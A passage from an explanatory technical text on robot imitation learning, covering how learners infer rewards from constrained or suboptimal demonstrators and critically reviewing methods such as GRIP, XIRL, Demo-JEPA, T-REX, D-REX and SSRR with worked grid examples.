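More precisely, the planner in the last row picks the route that would be best if every reward had the opposite sign. Most people would accept the first explanation, but all four predict the same behaviour, even when someone adds walls, moves the goal or starts the demonstrator on another square. A policy specifies behaviour in all of these situations, and a planner and reward can together do the same. More recordings therefore cannot resolve this ambiguity, although they can resolve some others in inverse reinforcement learning.

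Simplicity might seem to rule out the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone with a planner and reward that explain a policy can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. The pair therefore can't be simpler than the policy, except by a small constant that doesn't depend on which policy it is.
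2. The strange pairs need little more than the policy itself. For the second row, a short program can give a point whenever an action matches the policy. For the third, a short program can return the policy and ignore its input. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. The explanation most people would accept is probably more complex. It has to say which of the demonstrator's actions were mistakes or limits and which reflected what it wanted, and the policy alone doesn't contain this information.

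The backwards explanation in the last row can be built from the sensible one by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This adds only a few instructions, so a preference for simplicity can't strongly favour wanting to arrive over wanting to stay away, though the two goals lead to opposite behaviour.

### Objections to the result

The small constants in the argument could be enough to dismiss the backwards explanation. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But the constants depend on the programming language, and choosing a language in which sensible planners have short programs assumes that demonstrators plan sensibly. Penalizing length also doesn't rule out explanations that are shorter than the sensible one.

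Another objection is that the shortest program for a complicated policy might itself contain a planner and a reward. For example, a table of the best move in every chess position would be enormous, while a program that searches for checkmate is short. One could then look for the part of the shortest program that acts as a goal. This could work for simple agents, but nobody can compute the shortest program in general, and the program needn't have a part labelled "reward". A program for human behaviour might contain many parts that act like goals, including habits and cravings that people would rather not have.

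People work out each other's goals all the time despite this result, because they make assumptions. Király and colleagues attribute to infants the principle that, if an agent acts efficiently, knowing any two of its goal, action and constraints is enough to infer the third. A learner that knows only the action is missing the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a preference, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation alone can't supply them.

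For many robots, simple assumptions may be enough to separate what the demonstrator wanted from what it could not do. A constrained demonstrator is competent by definition, so it cannot be a planner that looks for the worst route. If the engineer also knows what the controls allow, finding the sensible explanation takes little guesswork. The result is a greater problem when nobody knows how the demonstrator's reasoning falls short.

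### Evidence from outside the recording

Known constraints are usually the easiest extra evidence to obtain. If a joystick moves one axis at a time, the engineer can remove every diagonal motion from the option set before inferring anything. Speed caps and joint limits rule out motions in the same way. Limits of attention or strength are harder to specify, so the engineer may need to estimate a range of plausible options instead.

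The engineer can also give the same person a less restrictive interface. Suppose the demonstrator on the grid can now take the diagonal, and chooses between it and the edge. Under reward A, the demonstrator takes the diagonal with probability 0.98, and under reward B, with probability 0.12. If the two rewards start out equally likely, seeing the demonstrator take the diagonal once raises the probability of A to 0.89, and seeing it twice raises it to 0.99. If the demonstrator stays on the edge, the probability of B rises to 0.98. This is the same value as in the first row of the earlier table, but here the assumed option set is correct.

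Comparing demonstrations across two interfaces only works if the person wants the same thing under both and knows how to use the new one. Someone who has used a one-axis joystick for months may keep moving in straight segments out of habit, so it helps to allow time for practice. The freer interface also has limits. Recordings with the UMI gripper show that preference wasn't the reason people didn't toss objects with a 3D mouse, but they don't show what people would do if their arms were as fast as the robot's.

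Asking the person to compare outcomes avoids this problem because they don't have to perform either behaviour. The engineer can show them two simulated runs, one crossing the middle diagonally in four moves and one following the edge in eight, and ask which is better. The option set is then known to be just those two runs. With the same rewards and $\beta$, choosing the diagonal run is as informative as driving it.

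But the person has to notice what matters. If the middle square has a freshly varnished floor and the simulation doesn't show it, most people will prefer the shorter route. Someone who has worked in the room might avoid the middle when driving but choose the diagonal on screen. When the driving and the on-screen choice disagree, it is better to find out why than to average them.

The most direct method is to ask the demonstrators why they acted as they did. An engineer learns more from an answer like "I went around because the joystick won't go diagonally" than from many more recordings. The question suggested earlier, whether they would still do it this way with the robot's body, also helps identify limits on what they could do. But people don't always know why they do things, and someone who has taken the same detour for years may invent a reason for it. This is less likely if the engineer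 asks neutral questions about specific alternatives, such as "Would it matter if the robot crossed here?", instead of asking people to justify themselves.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to answers and comparisons, because they are also behaviour. Interpreting them requires assuming that people usually answer honestly and choose the outcome they prefer. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that the demonstrator could have done everything the learner can.

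Sometimes the learner can act well without settling the question. If $p$ is the probability of reward B, the diagonal has an expected return of $-4 - 6p$. Going around the middle in five moves has a return of −5 under both rewards, so it is better whenever $p$ is above 1/6. A learner that is completely unsure whether the middle matters can therefore go around it, which takes one more move than the diagonal but three fewer than the demonstrator took.

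## Rewarding progress toward the goal instead of the demonstrated path

A recording can show where a demonstrator was going even when its reasons are unclear. If every demonstration ends at the goal, the learner can identify the goal from the last state and find its own way there, without working out which parts of the route the demonstrator chose. To do this, the learner needs a reward for progress toward the goal.

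Li and colleagues designed a method for constrained demonstrators, LfCD-GRIP (learning from constrained demonstrations with goal-proximity reward interpolation), or GRIP for short.

### Measuring progress

GRIP builds on an earlier method. In 2021, Lee, Szot and colleagues, in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, trained a network to estimate how close each state is to the goal. The labels come from the demonstrations. In a demonstration of $T$ steps, the state at step $t$ gets the proximity

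$$f(s_t) = \delta^{\,T-t}$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The final state gets 1, and the values shrink going backward from it. Proximity measures time, not distance, so a square right behind a wall from the goal can have a low value.

With $\delta = 0.9$, the eight-move demonstration on the five-by-five grid starts at $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, reaches the top right corner at 0.66 and ends at 1. The reward for a step is the increase in proximity:

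$$R(s_t, s_{t+1}) = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$$

This formula doesn't include the action, so the learner can use moves the demonstrator lacked. Suppose for now that the squares on the four-move diagonal have the values 0.43, 0.53, 0.66, 0.81 and 1. If we simply add up the rewards, the values in between cancel. Each route earns the difference between its last value and its first, $1 - 0.43 = 0.57$, so the learner has no reason to prefer the shorter route.

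With a discount factor of 0.9, the diagonal yields about 0.48 and the demonstrated route about 0.38. The preference for speed comes from discounting. A time limit also adds some pressure, but only on routes too slow to finish. Li and colleagues include a discount in their problem statement but omit it from the objective the policy maximises. As written, that objective would make the learner indifferent between the two routes.

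### Why the earlier reward discourages shortcuts

A network trained only on demonstrations may give high values to states it has no data about, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such mistakes. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues train the network to output 0 for states the learner visits, and they subtract a penalty from the reward where the five networks in an ensemble disagree.

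When the learner visits a demonstrated square, the network is trained on two labels for that square, the demonstrated value and 0. It learns a value between them, which is half the demonstrated value if both labels are equally common. This does little harm because it scales down the values along the whole route together. But a square off the demonstrated path has only the label 0.

The diagonal's values are then 0.43, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The learner loses 0.43 on its first move and gains 1 on its last, which discounting reduces to 0.73. The total is 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the demonstrated route. The penalty for disagreement widens this gap, since the networks are most likely to disagree about unfamiliar squares.

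Lee and colleagues designed their method to handle new starting points and goals, and left different embodiments to future work. In a maze where the demonstrations covered only a quarter of the possible starts and goals, their method reached nearly 100% success within two million steps, while behavioural cloning reached about 60%.

### Filling in values between familiar states

GRIP gives an unfamiliar state a value if it lies on a stretch of the learner's own path that begins and ends somewhere familiar. It first has to decide which states are familiar enough to trust. For this it uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. GRIP runs the network several times on the same state, with different units off each time, and measures the variance of the outputs. The threshold is the highest variance among the demonstrated states, and any state the learner visits with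 a lower variance counts as trusted. (An appendix to the paper mentions an ensemble of five networks for the same purpose, without explaining how it relates to the dropout.)

This rule has some weaknesses. One odd demonstrated state with high variance raises the threshold for every other state. Low variance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a network can produce consistent but wrong outputs for a state it has never trained on.

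Next comes the interpolation. Any proximity corresponds to a number of moves from the goal, $\rho$, so that 0.43 corresponds to 8 moves and 1 to none. Suppose the learner takes $n$ steps from one trusted state, $\rho_a$ moves from the goal, to another, $\rho_b$ moves from it. GRIP spreads the change in $\rho$ evenly over these steps, so the state after $t$ of them gets the proximity

$$\hat f_t = \delta^{\,\rho_t}, \qquad \rho_t = \left(1 - \frac{t}{n}\right)\rho_a + \frac{t}{n}\,\rho_b$$

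On the diagonal, $\rho$ takes the values 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 over four moves. These give the proximities 0.43, 0.53, 0.66, 0.81 and 1 used above.

The learner must have crossed the diagonal before its squares can get these values, but it doesn't have to discover the whole shortcut at once. It can begin by clipping the top right corner with a single diagonal move, then cut further inside. With $\delta$ and the discount factor both at 0.9, the returns are:

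| Moves to the goal | New squares crossed | Return when new squares are worth 0 | Return with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (demonstrated) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Clipping the corner uses only demonstrated squares, so it scores higher than the demonstrated route under both rewards. The next cut crosses one new square, and under the earlier reward it scores lower than the demonstrated route. With interpolation, each further cut increases the reward slightly, so the learner can reach the full diagonal one cut at a time.

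Wandering isn't rewarded in the same way. If the learner leaves the familiar area and never returns, the states it visited keep the label 0. If it loops back to the square it left from, the whole loop gets that square's value, so the learner gains nothing and loses time.

Interpolating too early can spread mistakes, because the values at either end may be wrong. GRIP therefore starts by replacing all the interpolated values with 0 and gradually replaces fewer of them, until it uses them all by the end of training. Halfway through, the new squares on the diagonal are worth about half their final values. On the grid, the diagonal overtakes the demonstrated route slightly before that, when about 47% of the interpolated values are in use. When Li and colleagues left out this schedule on a simulated picking task, the policy failed to learn the task.

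### Results in mazes

Li and colleagues compared GRIP with behavioural cloning, GAIL, GAIfO, the earlier proximity reward and a method that learns from ranked demonstrations. On the large grid described earlier, GRIP averaged 25.2 moves, close to the minimum of 24. Neither the earlier proximity reward nor the standard methods beat the demonstrator's 32 moves.

GRIP's result was sensitive to some settings. With ten rounds of pretraining on the demonstration instead of two, it averaged 33.5 moves, worse than the demonstrator. The extra training may have made the network so certain about the demonstrated squares that almost none of the learner's own squares met the threshold, though nobody tested this. Running the network three times per state instead of five raised the average to 29.5 moves. Changing $\delta$ between 0.9 and 0.99 made almost no difference.

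In Maze2D, a point moves through a maze by accelerating in two directions. The demonstrator could use only a tenth of the learner's range of acceleration in each direction. GRIP took 100 steps on average, compared with 264 for the demonstrator and 113 for the earlier proximity reward. Li and colleagues also measured how often some of the methods chose actions the demonstrator couldn't have taken:

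| Method | Attempts that reached the goal | Actions outside the demonstrator's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 69% |
| GAIL | 69% | 71% |
| GAIfO | 51% | 100% |
| GRIP | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that behavioural cloning and GAIL favour the demonstrator's actions. About 70% of those methods' actions were outside the demonstrator's limits, compared with the 99% expected from uniformly random actions. The random rate is so high because the limits cover only a tenth of the range in each direction. GRIP's 100% therefore isn't impressive on its own, and GAIfO had the same rate while missing the goal about half the time. The evidence that GRIP used its extra abilities well is that it always reached the goal, and in far fewer steps.

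The comparison with the earlier proximity reward is less clear. That method saved 92% as many steps over the demonstrator as GRIP did, so in this maze most of the benefit came from rewarding progress, which both methods do. The 800 demonstrations probably covered most of the corridors, so a learner could go faster without leaving the demonstrated corridors. On the large grid, every good shortcut left the path of the single demonstration.

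Even the remaining gap of 13 steps may come from failed attempts rather than slower successful ones. Li and colleagues count each failed attempt as 400 steps, the maximum length in this maze, and they give no success rate for the earlier method. If the earlier method took 100 steps whenever it succeeded, a failure rate of about 4% would account for the whole gap.

A simpler way to encourage speed is to keep the earlier reward and subtract a penalty for every step. Li and colleagues tested three penalty sizes and got averages of 111, 112 and 119 steps, compared with 112 without a penalty and 101 for GRIP in the same test. A time penalty doesn't solve the original problem, because it doesn't give new states a value. In tasks where failure ends the attempt, it can also encourage the learner to fail quickly to avoid the remaining penalties.

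### Results on robot arms

In two tests, a simulated Fetch arm had to pick up a block or push it to a target. The demonstrator could use a tenth of the learner's range of movement for picking and a twentieth for pushing. GRIP had the shortest average attempts on both tasks. It also stayed competitive when the learner had the same limits as the demonstrator, so the method seems to sacrifice little performance when the learner has no advantage over the demonstrator.

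Li and colleagues then loosened the limit on the pushing demonstrations from 5% of the range to 70%. GRIP did well with both limits. Behavioural cloning and the earlier proximity reward did much worse with the tighter limit, as expected if they depend on the quality of the demonstrations.

The last test used a real WidowX arm, which had to grasp and lift a cube. People gave 550 demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved the gripper along one axis at a time. GRIP then trained in simulation, and the resulting policy ran on the real arm. Behavioural cloning took 100 seconds and GRIP took 12. The other methods didn't learn the task.

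Li and colleagues describe GRIP as ten times faster, but by their own figures it is about eight times faster. (The conference's version of the abstract gives 11 seconds, which makes it nine.) Moving along three axes at once instead of one after another can be at most three times faster if the speed along each axis stays the same. The rest of the speedup must have come from something else, such as larger steps or fewer pauses.

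The task was also fairly easy. The cube started in one of three fixed positions, the gripper always pointed down, and the policy received the cube's position directly instead of a camera image. The test shows that a policy can far exceed the joystick's limits on real hardware, but it provides little evidence about cluttered scenes or harder manipulation.

### What the reward still takes from the demonstrator

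Li and colleagues acknowledge that GRIP doesn't suit tasks without a clear goal state, such as stirring a sauce to keep it from burning. They also expect it to have difficulty learning many tasks at once, because each goal needs its own measure of progress.

This approach also works only if the demonstrator reaches its intended goal. Suppose a short person wants to put a box on the top shelf but can only reach the middle one. The recordings end with the box on the middle shelf, so that state gets a proximity of 1. A tall robot will learn to put the box there quickly and never put it on the top shelf, because the goal it learned reflects the person's limited reach.

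The interpolation only gives values to states the learner has already reached by exploring, so the learner may never find a shortcut that takes a long, precise sequence of unfamiliar moves. Even for simpler shortcuts, the training runs lasted about 8 million steps in Maze2D and 80 million on the pushing task, which would be impractical on a real arm without a simulator.

The proximity values also depend on the demonstrator, though less obviously, because they measure progress in the demonstrator's time steps. Discounting rewards early progress as well as early arrival, so the learner may favour a route that quickly reaches a high-value state over one that reaches the goal sooner. Suppose that, on another map, the learner can jump in one move to a square four demonstrated moves from the goal. If it then follows the demonstrator's path, it arrives in five moves and earns 0.49. A four-move route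 through new squares earns slightly less, 0.48.

GRIP's reward covers only progress, so if the demonstrator slowed down near a person, GRIP treats this like any other delay, even if the demonstrator slowed down for safety.

### Learning the goal from videos of other bodies

GRIP compares states directly, so the demonstrator's states and the learner's must be described in the same way. Video of another body doesn't provide a shared description. A person asked to put five pens into a cup will probably scoop them all up, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. Few of the frames match, though both videos end with five pens in a cup.

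*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a reward from videos like these. A neural network called an encoder turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers, called its embedding. Temporal cycle-consistency trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to frames from the same stage of the task, without needing labels for the stages.

It works by going from one video to another and back. Pick frame $t$ of the first video, with embedding $u_t$. Its match in the second video, whose frames have embeddings $v_k$, is a weighted average:

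$$\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert u_t - v_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert u_t - v_j \rVert^2}}$$

The closest frames get most of the weight. Repeating the calculation from $\tilde v$ back to the first video gives an average frame number $\mu$, and the loss is $(\mu - t)^2$. If the search starts from frame 10 and returns to frame 10, the loss is 0, but if it returns to frame 14, the loss is 16. An encoder that tracks how many pens are in the cup does better than one that describes only the shape of the hand, because the hand looks much the same throughout and the search could return to any frame.

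After training, Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of all the videos' last frames to get a goal $g$. The learner's reward in state $s$, with $\phi(s)$ the embedding of its current image, is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale. This reward depends on how far the learner still is from the goal, whereas GRIP rewards the change. The learner therefore pays for every step it spends away from the goal, and it has a reason to hurry even without discounting. For example, if the reward rises evenly from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, arriving in four steps costs 1.5 in total and arriving in eight costs 3.5.

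### Whether XIRL removes limits

Zakka and colleagues tested this on X-MAGICAL, a simulated sweeping task in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a target zone. The agent can have one of four bodies, each of which supplied 1,000 successful demonstrations. The long stick, which sweeps up all the debris at once, took 48 steps on average. The medium stick took 60, the short stick 82 and the gripper 111.

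In each test, the encoder trained on videos of three bodies, and the learner had the fourth. XIRL did better than the other learned rewards and needed no more practice than the true reward, sometimes less. The true reward gives an agent nothing until a piece of debris is in the zone, while XIRL's also gives credit for getting closer. Zakka and Zeng (2022) estimate in *Robot See, Robot Do* that XIRL learned roughly two to four times faster than the alternatives.

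The test with the long stick is the most relevant to whether a learner copies its demonstrators' limits. All three demonstrators were slower than the long stick, which had only 50 steps per attempt, fewer than any of them took on average. It swept whatever it got into the zone at a pace they usually couldn't match, which suggests that the reward doesn't tie the learner to its demonstrators' speed. But nobody compared the learner's routes with the best ones for its body, so the test doesn't show how much else it copied.

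The encoder might also keep information about the body that has nothing to do with the task. *Learn what matters* (2022) describes a method that keeps only the parts of the demonstrator's state most relevant to the task. This method did significantly better than XIRL on the same sweeping demonstrations. In that comparison, XIRL ran on lists of positions and distances instead of the images it was designed for, with its settings unchanged, so it might have done better with tuning.

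The learned reward could also preserve the demonstrators' way of dividing up the work. Temporal cycle-consistency depends on the videos sharing recognisable stages. If all the demonstrators carry one pen at a time, the encoder has no examples of a hand holding five, so it may give that state a low value even though carrying five at once is an excellent way to finish the task. Zakka and Zeng say that rewards become more robust as the videos cover a greater variety of bodies, which should reduce this problem if at least one of those bodies can do what the learner can.

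Like GRIP, XIRL needs demonstrations that reach the goal. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, point out that XIRL defines the goal as the average embedding of the videos' final frames, so unsuccessful videos pull it away from the real goal. If a quarter of the videos stop halfway and the embeddings space progress evenly, the average lies an eighth of the way back toward the start, and the learner gets its highest reward for stopping there. Incomplete videos also lack some of the stages the alignment relies on. Mattson and colleagues found that having people compare or grade the demonstrations often helped, but the results were still worse than with good demonstrations alone.

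Zakka and colleagues also used XIRL with videos of people to train a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. Zakka and Zeng report that XIRL reached 80% of full performance about 85% faster than RLV, a previous method. The RLV results came from an earlier paper that used a different implementation of the learning algorithm, which may account for some of the gap.

The 2021 paper also includes videos of people moving five pens between cups by hand and with household tools. The average time ranged from 11 seconds with a bare hand to 38 seconds with a pair of clamps. The reward for an attempt that left the pens in the first cup was about half the reward for a complete one. But no robot was trained on these videos, and the paper reports no policies running on real robots.

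### Planning toward subgoals

A learner that keeps only the goal doesn't need to practise by trial and error if it can plan. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) describes an approach that extracts facts from a video, such as "the bowl is on the stove", and has the robot plan its own way to make them true. The robot doesn't copy the demonstrator's path, so it doesn't inherit any limits that affected only that path. But someone has to write the list of possible facts, and the goal has to be expressible in those facts.

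He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demo-JEPA*, avoid such a list by turning the video into a series of subgoals. The method uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of network that predicts the main features of future video frames instead of every pixel. It follows four steps:

1. A world model, trained on the learner's own movements, predicts how the features of its camera image will change after a given action.
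2. A second network receives the learner's current image and two frames from the demonstration, one a little later than the other. It predicts the features the learner's camera would record if the learner made similar progress. This prediction is the subgoal.
3. The learner searches its world model for the actions that end closest to the subgoal, using the same kind of search as MAIL, and carries out the best sequence.
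4. If the learner gets close enough to the subgoal, it moves on to the next pair of frames. Otherwise it keeps trying.

The learner's own dynamics determine the actions, so it never needs the demonstrator's. He et al. tested this with a Franka arm as the learner and demonstrations from a Sawyer arm in simulation and a UR5e arm in the real world. They compared the method with VPP, which bases its actions on predicted video, and XSkill, which matches videos to learned skills. In the last column, the learner got subgoals from real recordings of its own body doing the task, which wouldn't be available in practice.

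| Tasks | Setting | Demo-JEPA | VPP | XSkill | Subgoals from its own body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Simulated | 31% | 47% | 39% | 34% |
| Familiar | Real | 43% | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| Seen in paired videos, without action training | Simulated | 45% | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| Seen in paired videos, without action training | Real | 55% | 53% | 40% | 58% |
| New | Simulated | 36% | 4% | 3% | 42% |
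| New | Real | 25% | 0% | 5% | 28% |

Demo-JEPA was worst on familiar tasks but much better on new ones. On the new real tasks, removing a pot lid and moving a pepper, it succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 for XSkill and none for VPP. On the other unpractised real tasks, it succeeded in only one more attempt out of 40 than VPP.

Using the demonstrator's frames directly as subgoals failed on every task, so the translation between bodies is necessary. The translation also seems to work well, because the results are close to those in the last column. Even with subgoals from its own body, the learner completed only 28% of the new real tasks, so most of the remaining failures probably come from the world model and the planning. He and colleagues also tried giving the predicted subgoals to an ordinary imitation policy instead of a planner. The policy did better than the planner on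 real tasks that had paired videos (73% success) but worse on new ones (15%).

These results don't show that Demo-JEPA removes the demonstrator's limits. To train the translation in simulation, He and colleagues had the Franka arm replay the path of the Sawyer's gripper and paired the two videos moment by moment. The correct subgoal was therefore always the Franka with its gripper where the Sawyer's had been. Translation of this kind removes the Sawyer's appearance and joints but keeps the gripper's path.

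On the grid, a learner trained this way would get subgoals along the top row and down the last column, even if it could move diagonally. It could start on the next subgoal as soon as it reached the current one, so it wouldn't have to copy a slow pace, but it would still copy the detour. He and colleagues matched the real videos, which weren't replays, by how far the task had progressed. This leaves more room for the arms to move differently, but the subgoals still come from successive moments of the demonstration.

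The learner also gets stuck if it can't reach a subgoal, because it keeps the same target until it gets close enough. SILO, the system for robot arms described earlier, learns to skip states that are out of reach. The two arms in each test were similar enough that this mattered little. He and colleagues also measured only how often the learner succeeded, so an unnecessary detour that still ended in success would not have affected the results.

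Placing the subgoals further apart would let the learner choose more of its own route. With a single subgoal at the end, Demo-JEPA would keep only the demonstration's outcome, as XIRL's reward does. But the world model would then have to predict the whole task accurately, and He and colleagues already consider the quality of current world models the main constraint on precise or complicated tasks.

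## Exceeding the demonstrator with rankings, faster execution and further training

GRIP and XIRL let a learner exceed its demonstrator by keeping the demonstrator's goal but discarding most of how the demonstrator reached it. A learner can also improve on its demonstrations by comparing good ones with bad ones, running the same motions faster, or practising after it has learned to imitate. How much each of these methods helps depends on whether the demonstrators' faults are random errors that vary between recordings or a limit that all the recordings share.

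### Errors that cancel out

Suppose ten people cross the five-by-five grid along the top row and down the last column, and each takes one wrong turn in a different place. At every square on the route, most of them go the right way, so a clone that takes the most common action will cross in eight moves, although every person needed ten. But the clone will never move diagonally, however many people take part, because none of them do.

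More generally, suppose recording $i$ differs from the learner's best behaviour by $b + e_i$, where $b$ is the shared limit and $e_i$ is a random error that averages zero. The average of $n$ recordings then differs by

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but $b$ stays constant. The same cancelling can help language models outperform their sources. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) expect a clone to match the demonstrator's average performance, or at best slightly exceed it if the mistakes are spread roughly at random.

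### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Instead of averaging good and bad demonstrations, a learner can ask what makes the good ones better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method for this called T-REX. It needs a ranking of the recordings but not the demonstrator's actions. A neural network gives every state a reward, and $\hat J(\tau)$ is the total for recording $\tau$. If $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher, the network trains to minimise

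$$-\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}$$

The loss is small when the better recording in each pair has the higher total reward. The learner then trains on this reward by reinforcement learning. If it has learned that 14 moves are worse than 10 and 10 are worse than 8, it may correctly predict that 4 would be better still, although no recording shows this.

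T-REX beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 on Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 on Enduro, where the best scored 84. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. These scores are the best of three training runs, so an average run would probably score lower.

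The demonstrations came from an agent with the same controls as the learner, recorded at different stages of training. The results therefore show that T-REX can exceed a demonstrator's skill, but they provide little evidence about limits imposed by a body or an interface.

The rankings came from the true scores, which a real user wouldn't have. When Brown and colleagues paid people to compare videos of the games, 63% to 88% of their rankings were correct, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games. In a separate test with the one-legged Hopper, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs.

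### Making the rankings with noise

Ranking recordings is tedious, and may be hard when all the recordings are about equally good. Brown, Goo and Niekum's method, D-REX, makes its own ranked examples. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone many times at several noise levels, where the noise level $\epsilon$ is the probability of replacing the clone's chosen action with a random one. It ranks runs with less noise higher and gives the ranked runs to T-REX. T-REX then assigns a lower reward to features that become more common as noise increases and ignores those that are equally common at every noise level.

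D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. It raised the return from 188 to 973 on HalfCheetah and the best return from 1,168 to 2,072 on Hopper, but GAIL reached 2,700 on Hopper. These results are the best of three training runs.

A ranking orders runs by quality but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, with three runs, the D-REX loss puts the middle run's reward halfway between the other two. This holds whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, even though the run with 1% noise may be almost as good as the one with none.

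Their method, SSRR, estimates the harm in three steps:

1. It infers a first reward and policy from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.
2. It adds noise to the policy, scores the runs with the first reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores as noise increases.
3. It trains a new reward whose total for each run matches the curve, and the learner trains on that.

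On three simulated robots, SSRR improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. A real robot also learned a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than the user's.

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay point out that noisy runs cover only some of the ways to do a task badly, and that the effect of noise depends on whether it hits a critical moment. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that more noise may not always worsen performance in complex tasks.

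### When every demonstration shares a limit

Brown, Goo and Niekum give a condition that guarantees the learner will beat the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The condition is

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

$J^*$ is the best return the learner could get under the true reward, and $J_D$ is the demonstrations' average return. $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the learned policy and the best one, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. The gap between $J^*$ and $J_D$ must be large enough to outweigh the errors in the reward and the policy.

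The demonstrator and learner must share a state space, but their actions and dynamics can differ. A constrained demonstrator widens the gap in return on the left side of the condition, because the learner's extra abilities raise $J^*$. On the grid, the best return is 0.73 and the demonstrator's is 0.48, a gap of 0.25. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition multiplies the reward error by 20, so even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero, the guarantee requires an error below about 0.0125 in every state, including squares no demonstrator visited. A learner can still exceed the demonstrator without meeting the condition, but this is not guaranteed.

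Noise-made rankings can easily produce a larger error than this. Suppose D-REX clones the eight-move edge route and adds random moves in the demonstrator's four directions. The first three rows below are possible runs, and the last is the route the learner should find:

| Run | Moves | Moves onto squares off the path | Return at −1 per move | Return at −1 per move off the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
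| No noise | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Some noise | 10 | 2 | −10 | −2 |
| More noise | 14 | 6 | −14 | −6 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 3 | −4 | −3 |

Both rewards rank the first three runs correctly, with identical gaps between the returns, so the ranking loss is the same for both. The learner takes the diagonal with the first reward but stays on the edge with the second. The noise made the runs longer by knocking the clone off its path, so leaving the path looks as bad in the rankings as being slow.

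When noise is added in all eight directions, a random diagonal move can cut the top right corner and shorten the run to seven moves, but D-REX ranks that run below the eight-move one because it contains more noise. The proof that noise makes performance worse assumes that the clone often takes the best action. That assumption fails along the top row. The clone always goes right there, which is never the learner's best move, so a random action can only help.

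SSRR has the same weakness, because its curve measures how much performance drops when the learner departs from the demonstrated behaviour. SSRR failed to learn the simulated pushing task when Li and colleagues, who developed GRIP, gave it constrained demonstrations. The table-tennis result suggests that noise can still help when it worsens the same quantity that the demonstrator's limit does. If random actions slow the stroke and reduce its spin, the learned reward will favour faster strokes with more spin.

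Human rankings can do better if the recordings include suitably different routes. Suppose someone ranks an eight-move route through the middle above a ten-move route that doubles back along the edge. A penalty for leaving the path would give the opposite ranking, so this one comparison is evidence against that penalty. Someone has to record the route through the middle, but the demonstrators don't need to be able to move diagonally.

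### Beating every demonstration on every cost

If an engineer can list what makes behaviour costly, the learner doesn't need a ranking. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, train a learner to beat each demonstration on every listed cost by a margin. If $f_k(\xi)$ is cost $k$ of the learner's behaviour and $f_k(\tilde\xi)$ is the same cost for a demonstration, the subdominance measures how far the learner falls short:

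$$\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \alpha_k\left(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\right) + \beta_k\right)$$

The number $\alpha_k$ sets how much a difference in cost $k$ matters, and $\beta_k$ sets the margin.

Suppose the costs are time in seconds and peak force in newtons, with every $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ equal to 1. The learner takes 7 seconds and uses 7 newtons. A fast demonstration took 8 seconds and 9 newtons, so the learner beats it by at least the margin of 1 on both costs and the subdominance is 0. A gentle demonstration took 10 seconds and 6 newtons. The learner is faster but presses harder, so the subdominance is $7 - 6 + 1 = 2$. A clumsy demonstration that took 20 seconds and 15 newtons also contributes 0, so it doesn't affect the result, although it would worsen an average of the demonstrations.

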